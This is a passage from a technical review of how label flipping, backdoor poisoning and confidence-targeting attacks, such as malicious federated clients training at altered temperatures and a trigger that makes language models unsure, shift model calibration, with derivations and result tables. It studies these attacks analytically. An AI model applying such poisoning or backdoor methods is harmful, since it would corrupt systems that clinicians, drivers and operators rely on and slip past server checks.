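Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested the averaging case directly. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that reads a short text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named answers, such as the departments that could handle a support ticket. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged.

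The table shows their gap between confidence and accuracy with the sign reversed to match signed ECE. Average confidence is calculated from that gap. The last column is a prediction, calculated by multiplying the control's confidence by the share of labels that stayed correct.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed ECE | ECE | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 86.9% | 93.5% | −6.6 | 7.0% | – |
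| 9.3%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% | +4.6 | 6.4% | 84.8% |
| 19.4%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% | +12.3 | 13.1% | 75.3% |
| 39.1%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% | +24.3 | 24.4% | 56.9% |
| 19.4%, to a similar answer | 79.4% | 72.2% | +7.2 | 8.9% | 75.3% |

Measured confidence is 3 to 4 points below the prediction in every run, which is close for a rule that was not fitted to the noisy models.

With 9.3% of the labels flipped, average confidence dropped by 11 points and the model went from overconfident to underconfident, but the usual checks would miss this. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, and the ECE improved slightly. The model's answers differed from the control's on 8.1% of the test examples, which is less than the 9.5% difference between two models trained on clean labels with different seeds. Splitting the ECE into its two parts shows the change, as the overconfident part fell from 6.8 to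 0.9 points and the underconfident part rose from 0.2 to 5.5.

In the last row, each false label names the option that the clean models most readily confuse with the right one. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the same number of random flips, but average confidence was almost the same in both cases. In these runs, the choice of wrong option affected accuracy but had little effect on confidence, which depended on the number of false labels.

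Each noisy result comes from a single training run. The trainer also adjusts temperatures on held-back training examples, which included flipped labels in the noisy runs. That adjustment alone would lower confidence, and Khan and Misri had no run that separates its effect from that of training on false labels. Their trainer made only four passes through the data, which probably gave the model little chance to memorize.

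The evidence for longer training matches the theory less closely. In *ProSelfLC*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with randomly flipped labels and compared its accuracy with its confidence at different stages of training. Before the network began to fit the false labels, its accuracy was much higher than its confidence on the test images and on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled training images. The gap was larger with 40% flips than with 20%, and it peaked at around 21,000 training steps, when the network started to fit the false labels.

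Part of that gap comes from how *ProSelfLC* measured confidence over time. It used 1 minus the entropy of the predicted probabilities, scaled so that a uniform guess scores 0, instead of the highest probability. With 100 classes, a prediction that puts 80% on one class and spreads the rest evenly scores only about 69%. A calibrated model would therefore look about 11 points underconfident on such predictions.

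At the end of training, both networks were overconfident on the mislabelled training images and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones. On test images they were only slightly miscalibrated, whichever way confidence was measured. They did not reach the extreme overconfidence of the memorizing case, even though fitting false labels is known to harm accuracy. One explanation is that confidence on new images rose while accuracy fell, and the two happened to be nearly equal when training stopped. If so, a network trained for a long time on flipped labels can have a near-zero signed ECE despite a serious loss of accuracy, and the length of training matters as much as the share of flips.

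### Flipped labels in the held-out data

An operator who tests on a held-out part of a poisoned dataset will miss the underconfidence. If 20% of the held-out labels are also false, a model that is right on every clean image with 80% confidence will match only 80% of those labels, so its measured ECE will be 0.

With known random flips, the true accuracy can be recovered. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) starts from the two ways in which a prediction can match a noisy label. Either the label is intact and the prediction is right, or the label is false and the wrong prediction happens to agree with it. If $a$ is the true accuracy and a share $\epsilon$ of the held-out labels is false, the measured accuracy is

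$$\tilde{a} = (1 - \epsilon)\,a + \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - a)}{K - 1}.$$

Solving for $a$ in the example gives 100%, which reveals the 20-point gap. The paper uses this idea to build a corrected ECE, which requires knowing only the average share of false labels in each confidence bin, not which labels are false. The correction is harder to apply after an attack, because $\epsilon$ is unknown and the flips may not be random.

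Mistakes by human labellers can mislead in the same way. CIFAR-10N adds labels from three people to the original label of each CIFAR-10 image. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) merged the classes into animals and vehicles and adjusted a pretrained model's probabilities to match the three people's labels. ECE fell when measured against those labels but rose when measured against the original ones.

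### From flipped labels to backdoors

In a dirty-label backdoor attack, the triggered examples also carry false labels, but the trigger distinguishes them from clean examples. A model that has fully learned the trigger can therefore assign them the target class without changing its predictions on ordinary inputs. If the model fails to detect the trigger in some of them, those examples act as ordinary images with false labels.

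Let $r$ be the poisoning rate and $u$ the share of triggered examples that the model fails to tell from clean ones. Among every 1,000 training examples at $r = 10\%$, 900 are clean and 100 triggered. If $u = 0.1$, the model treats 10 of the triggered examples as clean, so 10 of the 910 examples it treats as clean have a false label, or about 1.1%. In general, the false-label share around clean inputs is

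$$f = \frac{r\,u}{1 - r + r\,u}.$$

| Poisoning rate | $u = 0$ | $u = 0.1$ | $u = 0.5$ | $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50% |

If we replace $e$ with $f$ in the earlier argument, clean confidence should shrink to about $1 - f$ times the control's value. A well-learned backdoor should therefore barely change clean confidence, while a half-learned one should lower it. The drop can never be much larger than the poisoning rate.

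This is a derivation, not an experimental result. It assumes that the model averages over examples it cannot tell apart, as in the flipped-label case. If the model memorizes them instead, overconfidence is more likely. The derivation also assumes that a picture whose trigger the model misses is otherwise ordinary, and that the triggered examples the model does recognize do not affect its predictions on clean inputs. The last assumption is the weakest, because a network uses the same weights for both kinds of input. The derivation also simplifies by treating each trigger as either recognized or missed, when a real model may partly recognize a faint one.

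In a backdoor attack, unlike with random flips, every false label names the target class. The probability that clean inputs lose therefore goes to the target class, and inputs that truly belong to that class lose none. If the 100 triggered examples above come evenly from the nine other classes and $u = 1$, the false-label share is about 11% in each of those classes and 0 in the target class. For a clean-label attack, the formula predicts no shift for any $u$, because every label is correct.

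*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) has a theoretical result with a similar structure. It bounds the poisoned model's error on clean data by the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the model is from the best possible classifier for the poisoned data, and the second measures how far that classifier differs, on clean inputs, from the best classifier for clean data. When $u = 0$, the two best classifiers agree on clean inputs, so the second term is zero. When $u > 0$, $f$ estimates their difference on clean inputs.

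Most backdoor papers don't report $u$. A rough stand-in is 1 minus the attack success rate, so an attack that succeeds 95% of the time would have $u$ near 0.05. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the predicted drop in clean confidence is then about half a point. Even the 1.1-point drop at $u = 0.1$ would be hard to measure. Lee and colleagues' unattacked CIFAR-10 models varied by about 1 point between seeds, so an experimenter would need about 15 poisoned models and 15 controls for an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size.

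### What makes a backdoor half-learned

In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) studied how easily different classifiers learn a backdoor. They started from a classifier trained on clean data and gradually increased the weight of the triggered examples in the training loss. The faster the loss on triggered test images fell, the more vulnerable the classifier was. Vulnerability depended on the poisoning rate, the size and visibility of the trigger, and the complexity of the classifier.

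To vary complexity, Cinà and colleagues changed the regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned function simple, in linear classifiers and support vector machines on two-class problems such as telling a 7 from a 1. They also fine-tuned ResNets for 10 or 50 passes through the data. Some strongly regularized classifiers were accurate on clean images while the backdoor failed. These cases have a large $u$ and would look like a successful defence. If the formula is right, their confidence on clean images should still be too low, and more so at high poisoning rates. Cinà and colleagues measured accuracy and loss but not calibration.

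Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor at all. Mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format can produce a reliable backdoor, both in language models and in an image classifier. Their explanation is that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the attacker's behaviour, and clean examples without the trigger remove that ambiguity. Diluting the poison can therefore lower $u$ as well as $r$, which both reduce the expected shift in clean confidence.

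### Clean confidence in backdoored networks

The most direct measurement of clean confidence comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), who were looking for a way to detect backdoors in *Confidence Matters*. They raised the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and tracked average confidence on the poisoned training images and on the clean training images of the target class. Clean confidence and clean accuracy stayed "relatively stable" while confidence on the poisoned images rose. When the attack success rate reached 85%, average confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned images and 0.92 on the clean ones.

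This result agrees with the derivation but hardly tests it. The clean images all came from the target class, where the formula predicts no drop for any value of $u$. They were also training images, on which a network tends to be more confident than on new ones. For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points only until the attack success rate passed 95%, so the expected shift in the other classes would also be tiny.

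Their table of clean accuracy is more awkward for the derivation.

| Attack | Labels of triggered images | Dataset | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | False | CIFAR-10 | 85.85% | 85.05% | 96.34% |
| TrojanNN | False | PubFig (faces) | 83.88% | 79.75% | 98.25% |
| CL | Correct | CIFAR-10 | 85.85% | 84.06% | 96.12% |
| SIG | Correct | ImageNet, 16 classes | 84.00% | 77.00% | 97.75% |
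| Refool | Correct | GTSRB (road signs), 13 classes | 99.32% | 98.07% | 99.98% |

All five attacks worked almost every time, so $u$ should be close to 0 and clean inputs should be unaffected. Yet clean accuracy fell in every case, by between 0.8 and 7 points, and the largest fall came from an attack with correct labels. If confidence on test images stayed the same, the models shifted towards overconfidence, but whether it did is unknown. Chance may explain the smaller differences, but a well-learned backdoor can evidently reduce clean accuracy for reasons other than false labels around clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' networks provide further evidence, since they lost accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, which the formula predicts should be unharmed.

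Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, found a different effect of the backdoor on clean inputs. They had trained networks classify images with dropout turned on. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's neurons and is normally used only during training. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10% and class 0 as the target. For each image, they compared the class predicted without dropout to the predictions from three passes with it.

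At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions on clean images changed class, almost always to the target class. Predictions on triggered images hardly changed. This happened with both BadNets and WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly.

Dropout also tends to shift the predictions of a network trained on unpoisoned data towards one class. In the benign network, about 60% of the clean training images that changed class went to class 3. The backdoor apparently strengthened this tendency and made the target class the favoured one. On the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, most, but not all, of the clean images that changed class went to a class other than the target. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that training leaves neurons biased towards features of certain classes, especially the class linked to the trigger. On this account, a clean image normally has enough distinguishing features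 to overcome the bias, but dropout removes many of them, so the bias determines the predicted class.

So the recognized triggered examples affect how the network handles clean inputs, contrary to the derivation's last assumption. The experiment provides little evidence about calibration in ordinary use, when dropout is off and most predictions are right. But blurred, dark or unusual clean images also give a network fewer usable features. If the same bias determines the predictions on those images, a backdoored model might assign too many of them to the target class. One could test this by comparing the backdoored model's signed gap on images it assigns to that class with the control's.

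A related property is how steady predictions are when the input changes slightly. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) added random noise to each test image, typically 250 times, and computed the entropy of the predicted classes, which is 0 if all 250 copies receive the same class and about 0.5 if 200 receive one class and 50 another. Predictions were steadier around images with a working trigger than around clean images, and the better the trigger worked, the steadier they were. Some of these attacks poisoned 15% of the training data, and others only about 250 of more than 50,000 images.

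Steady predictions around triggered inputs suggest that the network has learned the trigger as a strong separate feature, which corresponds to a small $u$. But Grosse and colleagues compared triggered with clean images in the same network, so we cannot tell from this difference whether clean predictions became less steady than a control network's. They also stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy, because overfitting might have affected the measure. Networks in use are usually much more accurate, and their confidence may behave differently.

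### Clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rises

Clean accuracy usually changes little as attackers raise the poisoning rate. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) raised the rate from 0.5% to 10% on three text datasets, and clean accuracy stayed around 90%. On a hate-speech dataset, the attack success rate rose from 0 to only about 60%, so the model had only partly learned the backdoor even at the highest poisoning rate. But all the labels were correct, so the formula predicts no drop in clean confidence there.

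An average over many runs can hide a few bad ones. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that recognize spoken words, using an inaudible ultrasonic pulse as the trigger, and ran each experiment 15 times. With ten possible words, poisoning up to 80 recordings left the clean accuracy of both convolutional networks at most about 0.1 points below the unpoisoned model's, and sometimes slightly above it. With 30 words, the larger network's average clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.14% with no poisoned recordings to 93.52% with 80. The standard deviation grew from 0.5 to 3.6 points, which suggests that most models were fine and a few were much worse.

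Those 80 recordings were 0.21% of the training data, so even if the network had overlooked every trigger, the share of false labels would have been too small for averaging to explain a loss of 1.6 points. Something else must have gone wrong in the bad runs, perhaps unstable training. An operator who receives one model from such a process cannot tell from averages over runs whether it is an ordinary one or one of the bad ones.

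Language models show a similar mix of small average effects and occasional large ones. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare backdoored models with controls fine-tuned on clean data. Some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and others changed the sentiment of its answers. On three common benchmarks, the average change in accuracy was about zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, backdoored models' scores changed by between about −7.5 and +10 points. Most of the models showed no sign of the harmful behaviour without the trigger, but their ordinary answers had clearly shifted. Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning attacks also affect answers to prompts without the trigger. They didn't measure calibration.

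Poisoning the much larger pretraining data seems to affect clean inputs less. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters against a control of each size. The poisoned models matched the controls on ordinary ability. On prompts without the trigger, they produced the attacker's payload in at most 0.02% of answers before the later training stages and 0.0% after them. A language model samples its answers from its probabilities, so the payload had almost no probability on clean prompts. This fits a $u$ near 0, but some tests used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, at which the formula allows very little leakage for any $u$.

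### The measurement nobody seems to have made

All this evidence on backdoors is indirect, because the experiments measured accuracy, confidence on training images or behaviour under dropout and noise. Two searches of a preprint archive, one over all years and one from 2025 onwards, found no paper that reports ECE on clean test inputs across the standard backdoor attacks in image or language models. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such a paper may exist.

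The closest language-model result, in Li and colleagues' *Too Fast to Doubt?*, concerns poisoned inputs, not poisoned training. All four model configurations had an ECE below 4% on clean inputs and a higher ECE on poisoned inputs. Some attacks, such as Lee and colleagues' attack on federated learning, are designed to change confidence through training, but their effects don't show what an ordinary backdoor does to confidence as a side effect.

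The models for the missing experiment may already exist. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), which tests backdoor detectors, describes training 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three attacks, including BadNets and WaNet. Each backdoored network has a clean counterpart with the same architecture, training settings and random seed, so the two differ only in their training data. The poisoning rate varies randomly between 5% and 50%, and the target class also varies.

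Comparing the signed ECE of each pair on clean test images would test the derivation over a wide range. If $u$ were 0.1 throughout, clean confidence should fall by about 0.5 points at a poisoning rate of 5% and by about 9 points at 50%. A well-learned backdoor should leave clean confidence nearly unchanged at any rate. If confidence stayed level and accuracy fell, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' attacks, signed ECE would shift towards overconfidence.

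## Poisoning that aims at confidence itself

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its answers. Lee and colleagues designed the Temperature Scaling Attack to do this in federated learning, and their tables give the fullest measurement of a deliberate shift in confidence on clean inputs. The malicious clients change how they train, mainly by altering the softmax temperature, but they keep their images and labels intact, so the attack is not data poisoning in the strict sense.

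### Training at one temperature and testing at another

A malicious client trains with a temperature $\tau$, computing its loss from $\text{softmax}(z/\tau)$, but the finished model runs at temperature 1. If honest training would bring the logits for some group of images to $z^*$, the malicious client reaches the same loss when $z/\tau = z^*$, so its training moves the logits towards $\tau z^*$. With $\tau = 2$ the logits double, as in the earlier pair of sign classifiers, so confidence rises and the predicted class stays the same.

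A temperature above 1 lowers confidence when applied after training. When applied only during training, it lowers the confidence used to compute the loss, so the network learns larger logits and is overconfident at temperature 1. A training temperature below 1 leaves the logits too small and the model underconfident.

In federated learning, honest clients pull the other way. Take a two-class task and a group of similar images of which 80% belong to the first class. Let $z$ be the gap between the two logits and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first class. Honest clients settle where $\sigma(z) = 0.8$, and malicious ones where $\sigma(z/\tau) = 0.8$. If a quarter of the clients are malicious and every client takes steps of the same size, the pushes cancel where

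$$0.75\,\sigma(z) + 0.25\,\sigma(z/\tau) = 0.8.$$

| Training temperature of the malicious clients | Accuracy | Confidence if all clients are malicious | Confidence if a quarter are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 80% | 61% | 75% |
| 1 (honest) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% | 85% |

A minority can therefore move the shared model by several points in either direction without changing a single answer.

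This calculation applies to images whose class is uncertain. If every similar image has the same label, there is no balance point, and the loss keeps falling as the logits grow. The temperature then controls how hard each client keeps pushing the logits apart. At a logit gap of 2, an honest client has a confidence of 0.88 and a push, defined as 1 minus confidence, of 0.12. A client training at $\tau = 3$ has a confidence of 0.66 and a push of 0.34, while one at $\tau = 1/3$ has a confidence of 0.998 and almost no push. Lee and colleagues explain the attack mainly this way.

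They also prove that federated training under the attack converges much as it would otherwise, provided that the malicious clients scale their learning rate with the temperature. The proof treats a malicious client's gradient as the honest gradient divided by $\tau$, which is only approximately true. If it were exact, the scaled learning rate would cancel the temperature and confidence could not shift, so the attack's effect on confidence comes entirely from the approximation error.

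### The federated experiments

Lee and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each experiment had 50 clients, 13 of them malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each took five training steps on its own data. Rounds therefore included 1.3 malicious clients on average, and about a fifth had none. The clients held different mixtures of classes, as real clients usually do. Every result is an average over five seeds.

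The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Average confidence is calculated here as accuracy minus signed ECE.

| Training temperature | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.27% | 60.6% | 7.72% | +7.72 |
| 0.5 | 68.61% | 64.8% | 3.89% | +3.81 |
| 1 (control) | 68.55% | 69.4% | 1.56% | −0.84 |
| 2 | 68.63% | 74.6% | 6.01% | −6.00 |
| 3 | 68.46% | 77.5% | 9.08% | −9.08 |
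| 5 | 67.63% | 81.1% | 13.46% | −13.43 |

Accuracy stayed near 68%. The largest loss, 0.9 points at $\tau = 5$, is about the same as the control's variation between seeds. Average confidence ranged from 61% to 81%. In nearly every row the ECE almost equals the absolute value of the signed ECE, so the model erred in the same direction at almost every confidence level. At $\tau = 3$ the shift from the control was 8.2 points, somewhat more than the 5 points given by the two-class calculation.

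Poisoning toward underconfidence had a weaker and less reliable effect. At $\tau = 0.2$ the signed ECE was +7.72 with a spread of 4.26 between seeds, so some runs probably shifted only a little. Underconfidence is also harder to see in the test loss, where the NLL rose from 0.89 to 1.12 at $\tau = 5$ but only to 0.93 at $\tau = 0.2$. A server operator who tracks accuracy and loss would have little reason to suspect the $\tau = 0.2$ model, even though its average confidence is almost 9 points below the control's.

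Lee and colleagues varied the share of attackers from 10% to 40%. Accuracy hardly changed, but the shift in calibration grew with the share of attackers. The signed ECE differed visibly from the control's even at 10%, and by 18 to 19 points in either direction at 40%. Changing how unevenly the data were divided among clients affected both accuracy and the control's own calibration, but the attack still moved confidence in the intended direction.

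The attack works within a moderate range of temperatures, because too high a temperature lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy started to drop noticeably at a temperature of about 10. At such temperatures the training probabilities are almost equal for all classes, so images that the network already classifies well affect a client's update nearly as much as those it gets wrong. Lee and colleagues describe this as the useful part of the gradient fading faster than the noise. Within the moderate range, malicious updates resembled honest ones closely enough to pass the server checks tested.

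### Attacked models with a lower ECE

The results on the other two datasets are harder to read, because the control models were not well calibrated to begin with.

| Dataset | Training temperature | Accuracy | ECE | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 (control) | 91.57% | 3.11% | +3.06 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.40% | 5.29% | +5.28 |
| MNIST | 3 | 91.33% | 2.78% | −2.74 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.09% | 5.02% | −5.01 |
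| CIFAR-100 | 1 (control) | 36.24% | 15.59% | −15.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 35.63% | 7.93% | −7.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.41% | 11.62% | −2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.57% | 38.19% | −38.18 |

The strongest attack on CIFAR-100 raised the ECE from 15.59% to 38.19%. The attacked model is right 38% of the time, but its average confidence is about 76%. Its accuracy is slightly higher than the control's, so someone comparing only accuracy would prefer it.

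On MNIST the control was underconfident, and an attack that raises such a model's confidence first improves its calibration and then makes it overconfident. In the earlier example, where the ECE fell to 0.85% at $\tau = 2$, the model was near the point where underconfidence turns into overconfidence. At $\tau = 3$ the ECE was 2.78%, still below the control's 3.11%, but the signed ECE had moved by 5.8 points and changed sign.

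On CIFAR-100 the control was overconfident, and all four attacks with a temperature below 1 reduced the ECE. At $\tau = 0.25$ every measure in the results table improved, with the ECE halving, the NLL falling from 2.71 to 2.61 and the Brier score from 0.80 to 0.79. On clean inputs from the same source, an operator would be better off with the attacked probabilities. But the attacker has still decided how confident the model is, and any correction or threshold the operator had tuned on an unattacked version would now be wrong. An attacker can hide in this way when the unattacked model is already miscalibrated.

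At $\tau = 0.2$, one run became badly underconfident while most of the others stayed overconfident, which the average doesn't show. The signed ECE averaged −2.93 with a spread of 13.94 between seeds, while the ECE was 11.62%. Lee and colleagues also plot one of the five runs separately, and it had a signed ECE of +22.3. If the table includes that same run, the other four must average about −9.

An attacker who wanted a particular confidence level would thus need to know how the honest clients' model behaves. But compared with the control, the average signed ECE moved in the intended direction in all 24 attacked settings, including those with a lower ECE.

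### Thresholds in a clinic and a car

To show the effect such a shift would have in practice, Lee and colleagues trained a heartbeat classifier on a standard database of electrocardiograms, with a quarter of the clients malicious. In their hypothetical system, a clinician reviews every reading the model classifies with confidence below 0.9. They counted unnecessary reviews, in which the model's prediction was correct, and missed reviews, in which a wrong prediction was not sent to the clinician.

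| Training temperature | Unnecessary reviews | Missed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | 1,647 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 8,465 | – |
| 5 | – | 1,812 |

The underconfident model created about five times as many unnecessary reviews, and the overconfident one let through about seven times as many errors. The paper's headline figure of 7.2 comes from the second ratio, and its abstract applies that figure to missed critical cases in healthcare or false alarms in driving. But the errors counted include wrong predictions of every kind, not only missed dangerous heart rhythms, and the driving experiment has no comparable number.

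Lee and colleagues report neither accuracy nor ECE for the heartbeat models, so some of the extra missed reviews may be extra errors and not just errors with higher confidence. Their description of the experiment also gives 10 clients in one place and 20 in another. The result is also limited to clinics that use a fixed confidence threshold. If a clinic instead reviews the 500 least confident readings each day, its choice depends only on the order of the readings. Multiplying all the logits of a two-class model by the same positive number does not change that order, so this kind of rule should suffer much less than a fixed threshold.

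The driving experiment used DETR, an object detector that proposes 100 boxes per image and gives each a probability of containing no object. The system keeps a box if that probability is below a threshold. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned DETR on street scenes at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 5. With the threshold at 0.3, the first attack filled the image with boxes, and the second left almost none.

Lower confidence can explain the flood of boxes. Flattening a box's probabilities brings them closer to equal, so "no object" can drop below 0.3 and the system can keep the box even if "no object" is still the most likely answer. Higher confidence explains the empty image less well. If the top answer for a box around a real car is "car", larger logits would make "no object" even less likely, and the system would keep the box. If such boxes disappeared, the detector's answers had probably changed along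 with its confidence. Measuring detection accuracy would test this, but the evidence consists of example images and the average number of boxes at each threshold.

In a last demonstration, GPT-2, a small language model, wrote a repetitive and partly garbled continuation of a sentence after an attack at $\tau = 0.5$. This single sample gives little indication of how often that happens.

### What the attacker has to control

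The Temperature Scaling Attack requires control over the training software on the malicious devices. Lee and colleagues point out that on phones this may mean breaking the operating system's protections. They leave open whether an attacker who can alter only the data or labels could achieve a similar effect.

Khan and Misri's runs suggest that randomly flipping a few labels can make a model underconfident on ordinary inputs, although their trainer's own temperature fitting may explain part of the drop in confidence. Nobody has shown an equally simple way to produce overconfidence on ordinary inputs through labels alone. A model that memorizes false labels can become overconfident, but its accuracy usually falls noticeably.

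Another kind of data poisoning raises confidence only around a chosen input. Obadinma and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Zeng and others (2023), which leaves the labels unchanged and targets an input from outside the model's normal domain, where the model should be unsure. A clean test set drawn from the normal domain might therefore not show any change.

### Lowering confidence by rewriting weights

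*Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (Aristodemou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Delphi, an attack that changes the model's weights directly. A malicious client takes the current shared model, picks a few neurons in its first hidden layer that strongly affect the output, and searches for new weights for them that bring the output probabilities close to a fixed target. The target gives the true class 0.25 and splits the rest equally among the other classes, so with ten classes each wrong class would get 0.083. A model that met this target would still answer correctly, but with only 25% confidence.

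Delphi has two versions. One uses a trust-region method, which follows the slope of the objective in limited steps. The other uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the weights already tried and uses it to choose the next ones. Aristodemou and colleagues measured accuracy, mean confidence and entropy, but not ECE. Their results for ordinary training on a single machine include both accuracy and confidence, so the difference between them gives the signed ECE.

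| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 confidence | Signed ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 confidence | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 76.8% | 70.2% | +6.6 | 51.8% | 38.4% | +13.4 |
| Delphi, trust region | 69.5% | 62.4% | +7.0 | 40.3% | 26.6% | +13.7 |
| Delphi, Bayesian optimisation | 24.4% | 22.5% | +2.0 | 14.1% | 12.5% | +1.6 |

The Bayesian version brought confidence on CIFAR-10 close to the 25% target, but accuracy also collapsed. The attacked models are less accurate and correspondingly less confident, so their average confidence matches their accuracy better than the control's does. The trust-region version lowered accuracy and confidence by nearly equal amounts and left the signed ECE about where it was. By these figures, Delphi is an attack on accuracy that also lowers confidence. If accuracy had stayed at 76.8% while confidence fell to 25%, the signed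 ECE would have been about +52.

The collapse probably happens because, at the target, the logit of the true class exceeds the others by only 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), so a small disturbance can change the answer. The first layer also feeds every later one, so damage there may destroy information the classifier needs.

Aristodemou and colleagues report that the Bayesian version halved mean confidence in the federated setting, where one to three of the six clients were malicious. But when every client had similar data and the attackers altered the same neurons in each round, the attacked model did not differ from the unattacked one.

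### A language model that is unsure on command

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor whose trigger changes a language model's confidence and is meant to leave its answer unchanged. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a trigger. The trigger was a short string, a slight rewording of the prompt or a rewrite in Shakespearean style. On triggered questions, the training loss pushed the probabilities of the answer options towards equality, with the original answer slightly ahead.

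Zeng and colleagues' attack success rate counts a question as a success if the trigger raises the entropy of the answer probabilities by any amount. A second version counts an increase in the number of options needed to include the right one with a chosen probability, and they report the lower of the two rates. With the string trigger, the reported rate was 100% for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. These rates measure how often uncertainty rose, but not by how much.

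The trigger lowered accuracy in two of the four models. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.4%, and Qwen2-7B's fell from 60% to 53.2%. The other two models were slightly more accurate with the trigger.

On clean questions, Zeng and colleagues tabulated only accuracy, which they say was very close to the original model's. They did not report confidence or ECE on those questions. The claim that the backdoor leaves clean behaviour alone therefore rests on accuracy, which an attack on confidence is designed not to change.

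The training method gives two reasons to suspect a shift in confidence on clean questions, in opposite directions. The first is that the label for each clean question is the model's own original answer, and the standard loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Llama 3 8B got about 63% of the clean questions right after the attack, so if it had learned its own answers perfectly, it would have been overconfident by as much as 37 points with no change in accuracy. Preserving the original probabilities would require using them as the training target, but the loss Zeng and colleagues give uses a single answer.

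The other effect is leakage from the triggered questions. Half of the training examples carry the trigger. If the model failed to recognize it in a tenth of them, triggered questions would make up 9.1% of the questions that look clean, by the formula from the flipped-label argument. The triggered questions come with nearly equal probabilities for six options, so they would lower clean confidence by up to about 8 points. Both estimates come from simple arithmetic and are at the upper end, and the fine-tuning made only two passes through the data. Measuring ECE on the clean questions before and after fine-tuning would show which effect is larger.

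### Altering the input and leaving the model alone

Obadinma and colleagues' attacks add small disturbances to test images but don't change the model's weights, so calibration on undisturbed images stays the same. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using their connections, and alters those connections instead of an image.

The results of these attacks clarify what the Temperature Scaling Attack can achieve, though they are not evidence about the side effects of poisoning. The table gives the ECE of image classifiers on disturbed test images. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer kind of network than the ResNet.

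| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, confidence lowered | ECE, confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 5.2% | 54.0% | 12.4% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 6.4% | 57.2% | 4.3% |
| ViT, Caltech-101 (objects) | 96.1% | 13.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB (road signs) | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% | 2.9% |

Raising confidence reduced the ECE of both vision transformers in the table because, as on MNIST, the unattacked models were underconfident. Lowering confidence did far more damage in every case, partly because average confidence cannot exceed 100%. A model's average overconfidence, which appears as negative signed ECE, therefore cannot exceed its error rate. A classifier with 97% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 3 points on average, but it can be underconfident by more than 90 points if it has many classes.

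The same ceiling helps explain why the Temperature Scaling Attack produced such different ECEs on its three datasets. At $\tau = 5$, the largest possible overconfidence was about 9 points on MNIST, 32 on CIFAR-10 and 62 on CIFAR-100. The measured ECEs of 5.0, 13.4 and 38.2 are 56%, 41% and 61% of those limits. Relative to these limits, the attack was about as strong on MNIST as on CIFAR-100, although the ECE on MNIST was less than a seventh as large.

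An accurate model can therefore have a small ECE even when a confidence threshold misses most of its errors. After the attack that raised confidence, the road-sign classifier had an ECE of 2.9%, an average confidence of 99.8%, and an error rate of 2.8%. With an average that high, at most about 1% of the images can have a confidence below 0.8, so more than half of the errors must pass a threshold of 0.8.

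## Label smoothing, by the trainer and by the attacker

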